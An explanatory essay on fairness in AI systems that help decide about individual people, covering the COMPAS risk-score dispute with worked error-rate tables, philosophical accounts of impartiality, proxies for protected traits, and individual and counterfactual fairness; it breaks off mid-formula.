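# Fairness in AI decision-making and the demand to judge impartially between people

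## What it means for an AI system to judge people

Fairness in AI decision-making is a field of research, law and philosophy about computer systems that help decide what happens to particular people, such as whether a defendant is released before trial, a claimant gets a benefit, or a job applicant gets an interview. Statisticians work in the field because most such systems make predictions, and anyone with the records can measure how often those predictions are wrong. Counting errors doesn't settle who has grounds for complaint, so philosophers and lawyers work in it too. The field rests on a much older demand that human judges apply the same standard to everyone and not care who in particular wins.

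Forecasts of this sort are older than AI. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that set off the current debate, was published by the American investigative news organisation ProPublica. It describes how criminologists long tried to identify dangerous prisoners before release, often using race and nationality until about the 1970s. Mandatory sentences made such forecasts less useful in the 1980s. The forecasts came back as states struggled to pay for their prisons, and by 2016 judges in at least nine states were receiving risk scores at sentencing.

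### Adjudicative decisions

An adjudicative decision settles what a particular person is due under a standard meant to apply to everyone. When a court decides bail, for example, it applies the law on pretrial detention to the defendant in front of it. Rulings on benefit claims and the screening of job applicants against the requirements of a post are also adjudicative. Setting next year's tax rates is not, because it doesn't decide any particular person's case, and neither is choosing a friend, because no common standard applies.

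Most uses of AI fall outside the definition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* separates algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens from those that supply information, such as search engines and translation services, and those that carry out a task, such as driving a car or recognising a phone's owner. The latter two kinds can still be unfair, as when a translation service works badly for speakers of a small language, but they do not rule on anyone's claim. The same software can fall inside or outside the definition depending on its use. A face-matching program is carrying out a task when it unlocks a phone, but a benefits office that uses the program to reject claimants as impostors is making adjudicative decisions with it.

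The systems that take part in such decisions differ in their inputs and outputs. A **risk score** takes in facts about a person and produces a number. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the score at the centre of the 2016 dispute, is a product of the company Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The software then produces scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of recidivism (committing another crime), of violence and of failing to appear in court. The questionnaire has 137 items, some filled in from criminal records. They cover topics such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs, but not race. According to the *Official Response to Science Advances*, which Northpointe issued under its later name, equivant, most of the items concern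 a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

A screening tool sorts applications or claims into those that go forward and those that are rejected or sent to an investigator. Its developer typically trains it on past cases, such as the records of employees who did well. The tool often computes a score internally, but unlike a risk-scoring tool, it applies a cutoff before an official sees the list. A human may never look at the file of someone it screens out.

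A language model, a program that reads and writes prose, can take in the claims and evidence in a case. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which settles disputes privately in place of a court, offers an "AI arbitrator" of this kind. The parties submit their claims and evidence and check that the system has summarised them accurately. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. The AAA trained the system on past construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it is limited to construction cases begun after 3 November 2025 that are decided on documents alone and in which both sides opt in. By contrast, the guidelines of Quebec's courts forbid judges to use generative AI to assess evidence, determine the outcome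 or draft the reasons, as Lee (2026) reports in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*.

Unlike a risk score, a ruling on who broke a building contract does not predict anything, so no later event will show whether it was right. The error rates below therefore apply mainly to scores and screening tools, and researchers need other ways to test language models as judges.

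### The prediction and the decision

When COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score of 8, someone still has to decide whether that means jail, a higher bail or nothing at all. That decision affects one person, but the prediction is a statement about what is likely, and its accuracy is measured across many people. If seven in ten of the people with a given score reoffend, then a score that puts their chance at 0.7 is accurate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even though three of the ten never do.

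Paul Zilly's case shows how a risk score can influence a judge's sentence. Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and in 2013 the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail. But the judge, James Babler, had seen a COMPAS assessment that put Zilly at high risk of future violence. He called it "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler then cut the term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given 18 months in the first place without COMPAS.

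Judging a person fairly also takes more than estimating their risk. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge whom ProPublica interviewed, observed that a man who had molested a child daily for a year might come out as low risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk would come out as high risk. Both scores could be accurate about the chance of reoffending, but it would be a mistake to base a sentence on the score alone. Courts can also change the consequences of a wrong prediction without changing the score. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) suggested that courts might replace money bail with, say, electronic monitoring. Someone wrongly flagged as high risk would then wear an electronic tag instead of being jailed.

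When a decision has only two outcomes, it usually depends on whether a person's score is above a threshold. The system flags everyone above the threshold, meaning it marks them for the unfavourable decision. Raising the threshold spares some people who would have done no harm, but it also lets through some who will do harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a court uses a system to score two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, and detains everyone the system flags. A positive is a person who has, or will have, the outcome the system predicts, which here is reoffending. Suppose also that the table records what each person would do if released, which a real court never learns about the people it detains.

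| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Positives, not flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Others, flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Others, not flagged | 350 | 740 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from these counts. Each is a share, and everything depends on what it is a share of.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who are positives | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
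| False positive rate | Among people who are not positives, the share wrongly flagged | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |
| False negative rate | Among positives, the share not flagged | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among people flagged, the share who are positives | 350 of 500 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |

In both groups, 70% of the people the system flags will reoffend, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders. But someone who will not reoffend has a 30% chance of detention in group A, four times the 7.5% chance in group B. The system could produce these results without data on who belongs to which group.

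The denominators are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number flagged. That is a different quantity, 100% minus the PPV. Here it is 30% in both groups, so anyone who used it would find no difference between A and B.

### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is black and was 18, and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and dropped them when a woman shouted. Vernon Prater, who is white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The two cases illustrate the stakes but prove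 little. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that even among Broward defendants with the highest score, about one in five did not reoffend, so anyone looking for a case like Borden's would find one.

The evidence is in the counts. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. It treated medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide told practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in those than in low ones. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 people, among them these:

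| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| PPV | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica based its accusation on COMPAS's two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS flagged black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were, it failed to flag white people far more often than black people.

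Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both races, and that the pattern in the errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. The reply has considerable merit, because a judge at a bail hearing can't know what a defendant will do and needs the score to carry the same information about everyone. COMPAS did well by that standard. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases, they found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 had reoffended. The rates were about as close at the other nine scores.

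ProPublica stood by its findings and replied that the system looks different to a defendant, especially one it has wrongly marked as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told its reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positive rate. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that the racial gap widens if only high scores count. Its figures support this, since the rates fall to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones, a ratio of three to one instead of two to one. ProPublica answered the complaint that it had ignored base rates with a regression, a statistical comparison that holds other factors equal. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants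 of the same age, gender, criminal history and later record of reoffending. This answers less than it seems to, because holding later reoffending equal means starting from what people went on to do and looking back at their scores, as the error rates already do. Northpointe's point was that a judge has to start from the score and estimate what the person will do.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders who were scored after 1 April 2014, too late for a full two years of follow-up, while correctly dropping the non-reoffenders from the same months. Removing these reoffenders lowers the base rates to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did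 not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled those cases correctly. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the gap between the PPVs, which Northpointe had found nearly equal, widens from four points to six.

Both sides' arguments are further weakened because these tables count people as "positives" if they have a new arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. If so, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

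With that reservation, both parties' figures were correct. They had divided the same counts by different totals. Northpointe used the number of people flagged, while ProPublica used the number who reoffended or the number who did not. Better programming could not have satisfied both sides, because when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general equalise the PPV and both error rates, as a later section proves.

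Choosing between the measures involves more than siding for or against black defendants. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey reanalysed ProPublica's data by sex and found the opposite of the pattern by race. The false positive rates were 32.4% for men and 32.1% for women, and the false negative rates were 37.1% and 39.2%. But 63.5% of flagged men had a new charge within two years, against 51.3% of flagged women. Someone who judges COMPAS by its error rates should find it unfair between the races but roughly fair between the sexes, while someone who judges it by PPV should find nearly the reverse. More data from Broward County will not settle which kind of equality fair judgement requires.

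## What impartiality demands of a judge

ProPublica and Northpointe both wanted courts to judge defendants of different races impartially, but they disagreed about what that requires. Philosophers and lawyers were working on the question long before 2016, and they have distinguished several demands that people tend to treat as one when they use the word "impartial".

### In what respect, and toward whom

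The American philosopher Bernard Gert gave an influential definition of impartiality, which he restates in the encyclopedia article *Impartiality* (2005). A person A is impartial in respect R toward a group G exactly when A's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of G will gain or lose by them. The question of whether A is impartial has no answer until someone specifies both R and G.

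To show why it matters in what respect someone is impartial, Gert describes a teacher who marks her students' exams without caring who does well, but favours boys when she calls on people in class. To show why it matters toward which group someone is impartial, he imagines two baseball umpires who don't care which team wins. One likes high-scoring games and the other low-scoring ones, so they call some pitches differently, within the accepted interpretations of the rules. Both are impartial between the teams, but one favours batters and the other pitchers. Similarly, a housing judge who resolves every close case for the landlord could be perfectly impartial between black and white tenants.

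What a decision-maker should consider also depends on whom they must be impartial between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She presumably has to choose on merit to be impartial between the candidates, but to be impartial between her children, she has to disregard merit and give them all the same care.

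On a strict reading, Gert's definition is too demanding for a judge. Many rules specify who is to benefit, and anyone administering a disability benefit must consider which claimants are disabled. Hooker makes this objection in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, using the example of a company that has a rule of rewarding its more productive workers. A manager who follows the rule lets it matter who gains, but he is impartial as long as he goes by past productivity and not by how much he likes people. Gert could reply that the manager applies the rule impartially without treating the workers impartially. That would save the definition, but impartial treatment would then be something we often don't want from officials. Hooker concludes that someone applies a rule impartially when only the distinctions that the rule makes relevant guide the decision. Combining his point with Gert's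 gives a definition that suits a judge: a decision is impartial if the identity of the people who gain or lose by it influences it only to the extent that the applicable standard makes relevant.

John Stuart Mill held in 1861 that impartiality means being influenced only by the considerations that ought to count in a given case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this circular, because anyone who uses it must already know what ought to count. That is a serious problem for a general theory of morality but a smaller one for a judge, who can usually look up what counts.

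The law often leaves room for interpretation, and a judge can show favouritism in choosing between reasonable readings. Hooker imagines a man, Ivan, who must divide the product of a joint effort in proportion to each person's contribution. Ivan counts strength for more than planning. That is a reasonable reading of "contribution", but he chose it because he likes strong people better than intelligent ones. He is therefore partial, even though every share he hands out is defensible under the rule. An appeal court that checked only whether each ruling was defensible would miss the same partiality in a judge.

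### The two rules of natural justice

English and American lawyers guard against partial judges with two old procedural rules: nobody may judge their own cause, and the judge must hear both sides. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter *Justice and Morality* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains these rules as guarantees of impartiality or objectivity, which help to ensure that a court applies the law to everyone who has done what it forbids and to nobody else.

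The rule against judging one's own cause removes a motive for favouring one side. It applies before the judge has decided anything, so the losing party doesn't have to prove that a shareholding or a family tie swayed the ruling, which would usually be impossible. The judge must also hear both sides so that she has the information she needs to decide between them. A housing judge who has read only the landlord's papers can't tell a tenant who paid the rent from one who didn't, even if she has no wish to favour the landlord.

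### Treating like cases alike

Hart says the leading precept of justice is to treat like cases alike and different cases differently. But any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so he calls the precept an "empty form" until someone settles which likenesses matter. It would be unjust to treat red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, and equally unjust to treat the insane the same as the sane. Which likenesses matter depends on the purpose, even though the demand for like treatment stays constant.

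When a judge applies a law, the law determines which similarities and differences between people are relevant. Everyone who has done what it forbids counts as alike, whatever their hair colour. Formal justice means applying one general rule evenly to all the cases it covers. A critic of the law itself has less guidance, although Hart thinks the law's aim sometimes determines which differences are relevant. If a law exists to relieve poverty, for example, the relevant difference between claimants is how much they need.

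Gert denies that impartiality means treating like cases alike, though he reports that almost all philosophers take that definition to be trivially true. His counterexample is an umpire who feels unappreciated and changes the strike zone, the area a good pitch has to pass through, every three innings. He alternates between the widest and narrowest zones the rules allow, without caring which team this hurts. He is a bad umpire because he is inconsistent, but he is impartial between the teams. Gert is right that inconsistency and partiality are separate faults. He also concedes that people will reasonably suspect an inconsistent umpire of partiality, because they see only his calls, not his reasons.

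In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the American law professor Peter Westen went further than Hart and argued that lawyers should give up the maxim altogether. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the argument before attacking it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "likes" meant people who are, the maxim would apply to nobody.
2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If that were enough to make them "likes", the maxim would require the same treatment for everybody.
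3. So "likes" has to mean people who are alike in a respect that matters morally.
4. Nature does not settle which respects matter morally. That takes a standard which prescribes a certain treatment for certain people.
5. Anyone who has such a standard can apply it to each person separately. Everyone then gets the right treatment, and comparing them adds nothing.

The maxim is therefore circular, because it amounts to the claim that people who should get the same treatment under a rule should get the same treatment under that rule. Suppose everyone with an income below £10,000 qualifies for a benefit. Two claimants with incomes of £9,000 should each receive it because each is under the limit, and an official can decide either claim without knowing about the other. Westen also thought the maxim was harmful because it confuses people and leads them into errors of logic.

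Burton replies that rules have the same problem. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, but the word "speech" does not settle whether a person may hang the state governor in effigy. A court has to decide whether that is more like criticising the governor in public or more like hanging someone, so it needs a view of which cases are alike before it can apply the rule. If lawyers had to banish the maxim for being empty, they would have to banish rules too. This is a good reply where a rule's wording is vague, but it does little against the income limit, which an official can apply without analogies.

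*In Defense of Equality*, another reply to Westen, argues that he proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. On this view we still need the idea of equality, because nothing else explains why it matters that two people got different treatment.

Peters gives the most direct answer to the last step. He agrees with Westen that the traditional maxim is a tautology, but he identifies a related principle that is not: the way a court treated one person is itself a reason for how it should treat the next. Suppose twins commit a burglary together, and a judge gives one of them probation. Before sentencing the other, the judge decides that prison was the correct sentence. The rule, applied to the second twin separately, requires prison. On Peters's principle, his brother's probation is a reason to give him probation too. If that reason has any weight, comparing people adds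 something, and courts that follow precedent act as though the reason does have weight. However, a judge who follows this principle may have to repeat a mistake.

### What people are due, alone and beside others

If only one of two twins goes to prison, he can complain that he fared worse than his brother. An innocent man in prison can complain without comparing himself to anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg divided justice in 1974 into comparative justice, which concerns what a person is due in relation to others, and non-comparative justice, which concerns what a person is due regardless of how others fare. American constitutional law has a rough counterpart. The equal protection clause largely covers complaints of being treated worse than other people, and the due process clause covers complaints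 of being treated worse than one should be.

The two kinds of justice can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of several candidates who deserve an academic honour about equally, when there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some of them is a comparative injustice. Honouring nobody treats them equally but gives every candidate less than they deserve. Hart observes that a law can be unjust while treating everyone alike. His example is English law's failure to compensate people for invasions of privacy.

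The court in the worked example could run into the same conflict. It detains 30% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, against 7.5% of such people in group B. It could close the gap by detaining 240 people in group B who would not reoffend, instead of 60. That would remove group A's comparative complaint, but it would also put 180 more people in jail who would not reoffend.

The philosopher John Broome argues that when several people have claims on the same good, fairness requires satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. A claim, in his sense, is a duty to a particular person to give them the good. Other reasons for giving it to them, such as that they would make the best use of it, are not claims. When the good is indivisible, as with a single council flat, a lottery can stand in for proportional shares. A family whose claim is twice as strong as another's would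 get twice as many tickets.

Broome's account of fairness is entirely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that if people with equal claims all get the same amount, fairness is perfect even when that amount is nothing. According to *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths*, several later writers, including Hooker, want to add a non-comparative part. The example of bail supports their view. Interviews and council flats are scarce, so someone with a claim has to go without, and the question is how to choose. Freedom before trial is not scarce in that way. A court that jailed everyone with an equal claim to release would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense, even though nobody would get what they were due. Broome's lotteries also require someone to measure the strength of each claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that one family's claim is exactly twice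 as strong as another's.

### Four judges

Impartiality is easy to confuse with four other things: consistency (the same facts always lead to the same decision), accuracy (each person gets what the law prescribes), neutrality (the rule itself favours no group) and equality of outcome (everyone ends up with the same result). Four imaginary judges illustrate the differences.

| The judge | Impartial | Consistent | Accurate | Neutral rule | Equal outcomes |
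|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every accused person a year in jail | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only on average |
| Rules correctly but has a stake | Not if the stake sways her | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honestly applies an unjust law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A judge who is equally harsh to everyone has no favourites, but he ignores the difference between guilt and innocence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to illustrate a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The judge gives the accused equal treatment but does not treat them as equals, which would mean responding to each person's rights and what they deserve. A milder judge might give the maximum lawful sentence to everyone who is guilty. He would be accurate as well as impartial, and defendants could complain only that the sentence was more than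 they deserved.

Tossing a coin is a fair way to decide which team starts a game, because neither team has a claim to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who tosses a coin to choose which son gets a family heirloom, when he has already promised it to one of them. The toss is impartial between the sons but ignores the promise. People in court are usually in the sons' position, since one side has the better claim. Yet a coin would give both groups in the worked example the same error rates. It would wrongly flag half the people in each group who would not reoffend and miss half of those who would, without anyone looking at a single file. The PPVs would still differ, because 50% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 20% in group B.

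Suppose a judge owns shares in a company that sues in her court. She rules for the company, and the law is on its side. The correct ruling doesn't show that she was impartial, because she might have ruled for the company even if the law had favoured the other party. If so, she was partial and reached the right answer by luck. Nobody can rerun the case to find out, which is a good reason to disqualify her in advance, however accurate her rulings are.

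Hart gives the example of an unjust law that bars black people from public parks. A judge who convicts only people who broke it, each after a fair trial, has administered the law justly, but the law is still not neutral, however impartially he applies it. Hooker, following Feinberg, adds that applying a terrible rule impartially may be worse than applying it with partiality, since a judge who let his friends off would at least spare someone.

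### Judging without favourites

A risk score has no relatives or financial interests, so it can't be partial in the way a corrupt judge is. But software can still fail in ways that require no motive. It can be inaccurate, reach a result without taking in one side's evidence, enforce an unjust law, or produce very unequal outcomes. A language model can also be inconsistent, producing different rulings from the same file.

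Whether a machine can violate impartiality itself depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The bank's program learns to count the name against applicants and rejects the next Jamila, even though she would have repaid. If "influence" in Gert's definition means a motive, the program was impartial, because it had no motive to disfavor her. It was not impartial on Hooker's account, because no sensible lending standard makes a first name relevant. The encyclopedia also reports a later version in which Hooker calls the application of a rule partial only if partiality sometimes guides the person applying it. On that version, the program would again not be partial. His earlier account works better for machines, because Jamila can complain that her identity made a difference when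 it shouldn't have, whether or not anyone disliked her.

A machine can also pass on someone else's partiality. If a program learns from the rulings of the housing judge who favoured landlords, it is likely to favour landlords too. Software has no stake in the cases it decides, but the people who build it and choose its threshold may have one. For example, a benefits office that saves money on every claim it rejects has a financial reason to choose a threshold that rejects more claims.

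### Like cases in the COMPAS dispute

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to "treat like cases alike", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For ProPublica's purposes, two defendants are alike if neither will reoffend, so a black defendant who won't reoffend should be no more likely to be rated high risk than a white defendant who won't. For Northpointe's purposes, two defendants are alike if they have the same score, so they should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

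ProPublica groups defendants by whether they later reoffended, which a judge can't use to decide a case because nobody knows it until afterwards. Northpointe groups them by risk score, which is available at the hearing but is created by the software. Two people who both score 7 may differ in important ways that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

Hart's suggestion of looking at the aim of the law does not settle the dispute. Both sides could agree that pretrial detention aims to hold dangerous people and release the rest, and still disagree about whether fairness means equal chances of wrongful detention or equally reliable scores. Their disagreement does not prove that either side is biased. Gert observes that if impartial people always agreed, every split decision of the US Supreme Court would show that at least one well-informed justice was partial. Westen was right at least that someone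 has to decide which likeness matters before the maxim can be of any use, and that the maxim does not help with that decision.

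## Ignoring group membership, and the problem of proxies

If race should make no difference to a bail decision, the obvious precaution is to keep race out of the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues define it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) as making decisions without explicitly using a protected trait. The University of Toronto's lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* describe a similar legal principle, anti-classification, under which two people who differ only in a protected trait should get the same output.

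Blindness to group membership has several advantages. An official who doesn't know a claimant's race can't favour or punish her for it. Blindness also fits the legal ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A system without data on sex can't openly apply one rule to men and another to women. Blindness is also easy to check, because an auditor can read the list of inputs before anyone uses the system. COMPAS passes this check for race, since its questionnaire doesn't ask about it. Working out COMPAS's error rates was harder, and ProPublica needed two years of arrest records to do it.

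### Postcodes in lending

Suppose a bank deletes race and names from its records before it trains a program to predict who will repay a loan, and an applicant's postcode turns out to be a strong predictor. Where housing is segregated, postcode is also closely correlated with race, so the program may reject many of the same black applicants it would have rejected if it had used race directly. Long before they had computers, lenders practised redlining, in which they denied or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour.

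Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a redundant encoding, meaning that other data contain the deleted information. They cite a study of Facebook which found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own stated preference would therefore hide very little. A program given months or years of someone's online activity can pick up such patterns without its developers noticing.

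To find out whether a system is using proxies for race, it isn't enough to check its list of inputs; its decisions have to be compared with the race of the people it judged, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. A bank that wants to know whether its lending is blind to race in practice therefore needs data on race, even if it doesn't give that data to the program.

### Recidivism scores that ignore sex

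The program can use postcodes to recover what the bank deleted, whereas risk scores that ignore sex can be inaccurate because the information is missing. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 men and 40% of 250 women will reoffend, and that all of them are the same age and have the same criminal record. A tool that ignores sex can't distinguish the men from the women, so its best estimate for everyone is 700 out of 1,250, or 56%. That is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women.

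Actual risk assessment tools tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), which warns that courts may jail women who are much less likely to reoffend than their scores suggest. In the COMPAS data, women reoffended less often than men with the same score. A 2016 study found that the PCRA, a US federal tool, predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's recidivism, as Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* reports. The error is sometimes small. In Kentucky data, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) found that men reoffended consistently more often than women with the same Arnold score, but judged the gap small enough for the score to be acceptable for both.

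Developers can usually correct the error by adding sex to the inputs, though *Designing Equitable Algorithms* notes that the law may forbid this or the public may not accept it. Adding sex alone may not be enough. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a risk score that West Yorkshire Police use in England, and observes that such models may misjudge women if the inputs don't include coercion and gender-based violence, which drive some women's offending.

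A woman judged by a score that ignores sex can complain that the court is jailing her for a risk that men pose. But if the score uses sex, a man can complain that he is in jail while a woman with the same record is free. Eric Loomis, whose case against COMPAS a later section describes, objected that it took his sex into account. The woman and the man can both appeal to impartiality. Hooker's test is whether the relevant standard makes sex relevant, and if the standard is how dangerous someone is, sex is evidence of that. But the same argument would allow the score to use race, because base rates in Broward County differ by race too. Someone who wants to use sex but not race needs a further reason, such as the worry that heavier policing distorts the arrest figures for black people.

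### What makes a trait a proxy

If the law forbids lenders to use race, it would be odd to let them use a perfect proxy for it. A ban on proxies needs a definition of a proxy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four definitions. The table applies them to the bank's use of postcodes and to a program that screens applicants for software jobs. That program has learned from data on past employees to mark down graduates of five women's colleges.

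| A trait is a proxy if | Postcode, for race | Women's college, for sex |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates strongly with the protected trait | Depends on how segregated the area is | Depends on whether the correlation must run both ways |
| it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait | No | Probably |
| past injustice explains the correlation | Yes, at least in part | Debatable |
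| someone uses it in order to select by the protected trait | Only if the bank does so | Only if the employer does so |

Anyone who defines a proxy by correlation has to specify how strong the correlation must be, and in which direction. Nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but most women went somewhere else, so the applicants whom the program leaves alone include many women as well as men. The US Supreme Court faced the same pattern in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs when almost all veterans were men. The court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans included many men.

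On the second account, whether a trait is a proxy depends on why it is predictive. An employer can test this by comparing women with other women. If graduates of the five colleges do as well in the job as other women, the employer learns nothing from the college beyond the applicant's sex, and marking applicants down for it amounts to marking down women. The same comparison among black borrowers would probably show that postcode is not a proxy for race, because postcodes also reflect income and wealth, which affect whether people repay. This result is awkward for anyone who treats redlining as the standard example of a proxy.

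The postcode does count as a proxy under the third account, because housing discrimination helped to create segregated neighbourhoods. It is less clear whether women's colleges count. Many of them opened when leading men's colleges refused women, but those that still admit only women do so by choice. The account may also be too broad. If past discrimination is part of why black Americans have lower average incomes, then income is a proxy for race as well, and a bank can hardly lend without asking about income.

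Intention also mattered in *Feeney*, since the court saw no evidence that the legislature had adopted the preference in order to keep women out. An account based on intention alone would excuse most machine learning, because the program can find the pattern without anyone intending it. Such an account also leaves open whether the intention must be hostile. American legal scholars disagree, for example, about whether a university may choose race-neutral admissions criteria in order to admit more black students.

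The second account fits the ban on disparate treatment best, because using a trait that predicts only through its link to sex amounts to using sex itself. The complaint about postcodes is that they may pass on the effects of an old injustice even if they are accurate evidence of a borrower's chance of repaying. That complaint is closer to disparate impact, the subject of the next section.

### Individual fairness

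Dwork and colleagues wanted decision-makers to treat similar people similarly, whether or not that means looking at a protected trait. Their condition, now known as individual fairness, is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the task at hand, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest. M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, such as a 30% chance of detention and a 70% chance of release. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. When the only outcomes are detention and release, D is the gap between their chances of detention. So if d is 0.1 for two defendants and one has a 30% chance of detention, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

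An ordinary threshold breaks this condition. A defendant just above the cutoff is certain to go to jail and one just below is certain to go free, so D is 1 although the two hardly differ. To comply, a court would have to raise the chance of detention gradually and draw lots for people near the line. Dwork and colleagues had online advertising in mind, where choosing at random which credit card to show someone does little harm, but a lottery for jail would be much harder to defend.

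The condition also limits how differently a system may treat similar people, but does not require it to treat dissimilar people differently. A judge who jails everyone satisfies it, as does one who decides every case by tossing a coin. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose choosing, from all the rules that meet the condition, the one that best serves the decision-maker's aims. A computer can find that rule efficiently.

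The result then depends on d, the similarity metric. Suppose a man and a woman from the example above have the same record, but he has a 60% chance of reoffending and she has a 40% chance. If the metric ignores sex, the distance between them is 0 and they must have the same chance of detention. If it measures their actual risk, they are 0.2 apart, and the court may treat the woman more leniently. Individual fairness allows either metric. Westen's objection to "treat like cases alike" applies here too, because whoever chooses the metric has already decided which similarities matter.

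Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the metric or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the availability of a metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions Ilvento's alternative, which uses a human arbiter. Some institutions already use metrics of a sort, such as credit scores or the mix of grades and test scores that colleges use to admit students. Machine learning can also help build a metric for people within one group, but Dwork and colleagues think that comparisons between groups, which are the ones people argue about, may need human insight.

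In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which features matter for American recidivism scores by running an experiment with human participants. They concluded that the fairness metric should take account of age and sex but ignore race, which supports adding sex to the scores. But the experiment is evidence of what people find acceptable, and a majority can be wrong about which differences matter, as many people were when the law kept black people out of public parks.

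### Counterfactual fairness

American courts often ask what would have happened if one fact about a person had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Kusner and colleagues turned this kind of question into a condition on predictions. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected trait been different:

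P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a)

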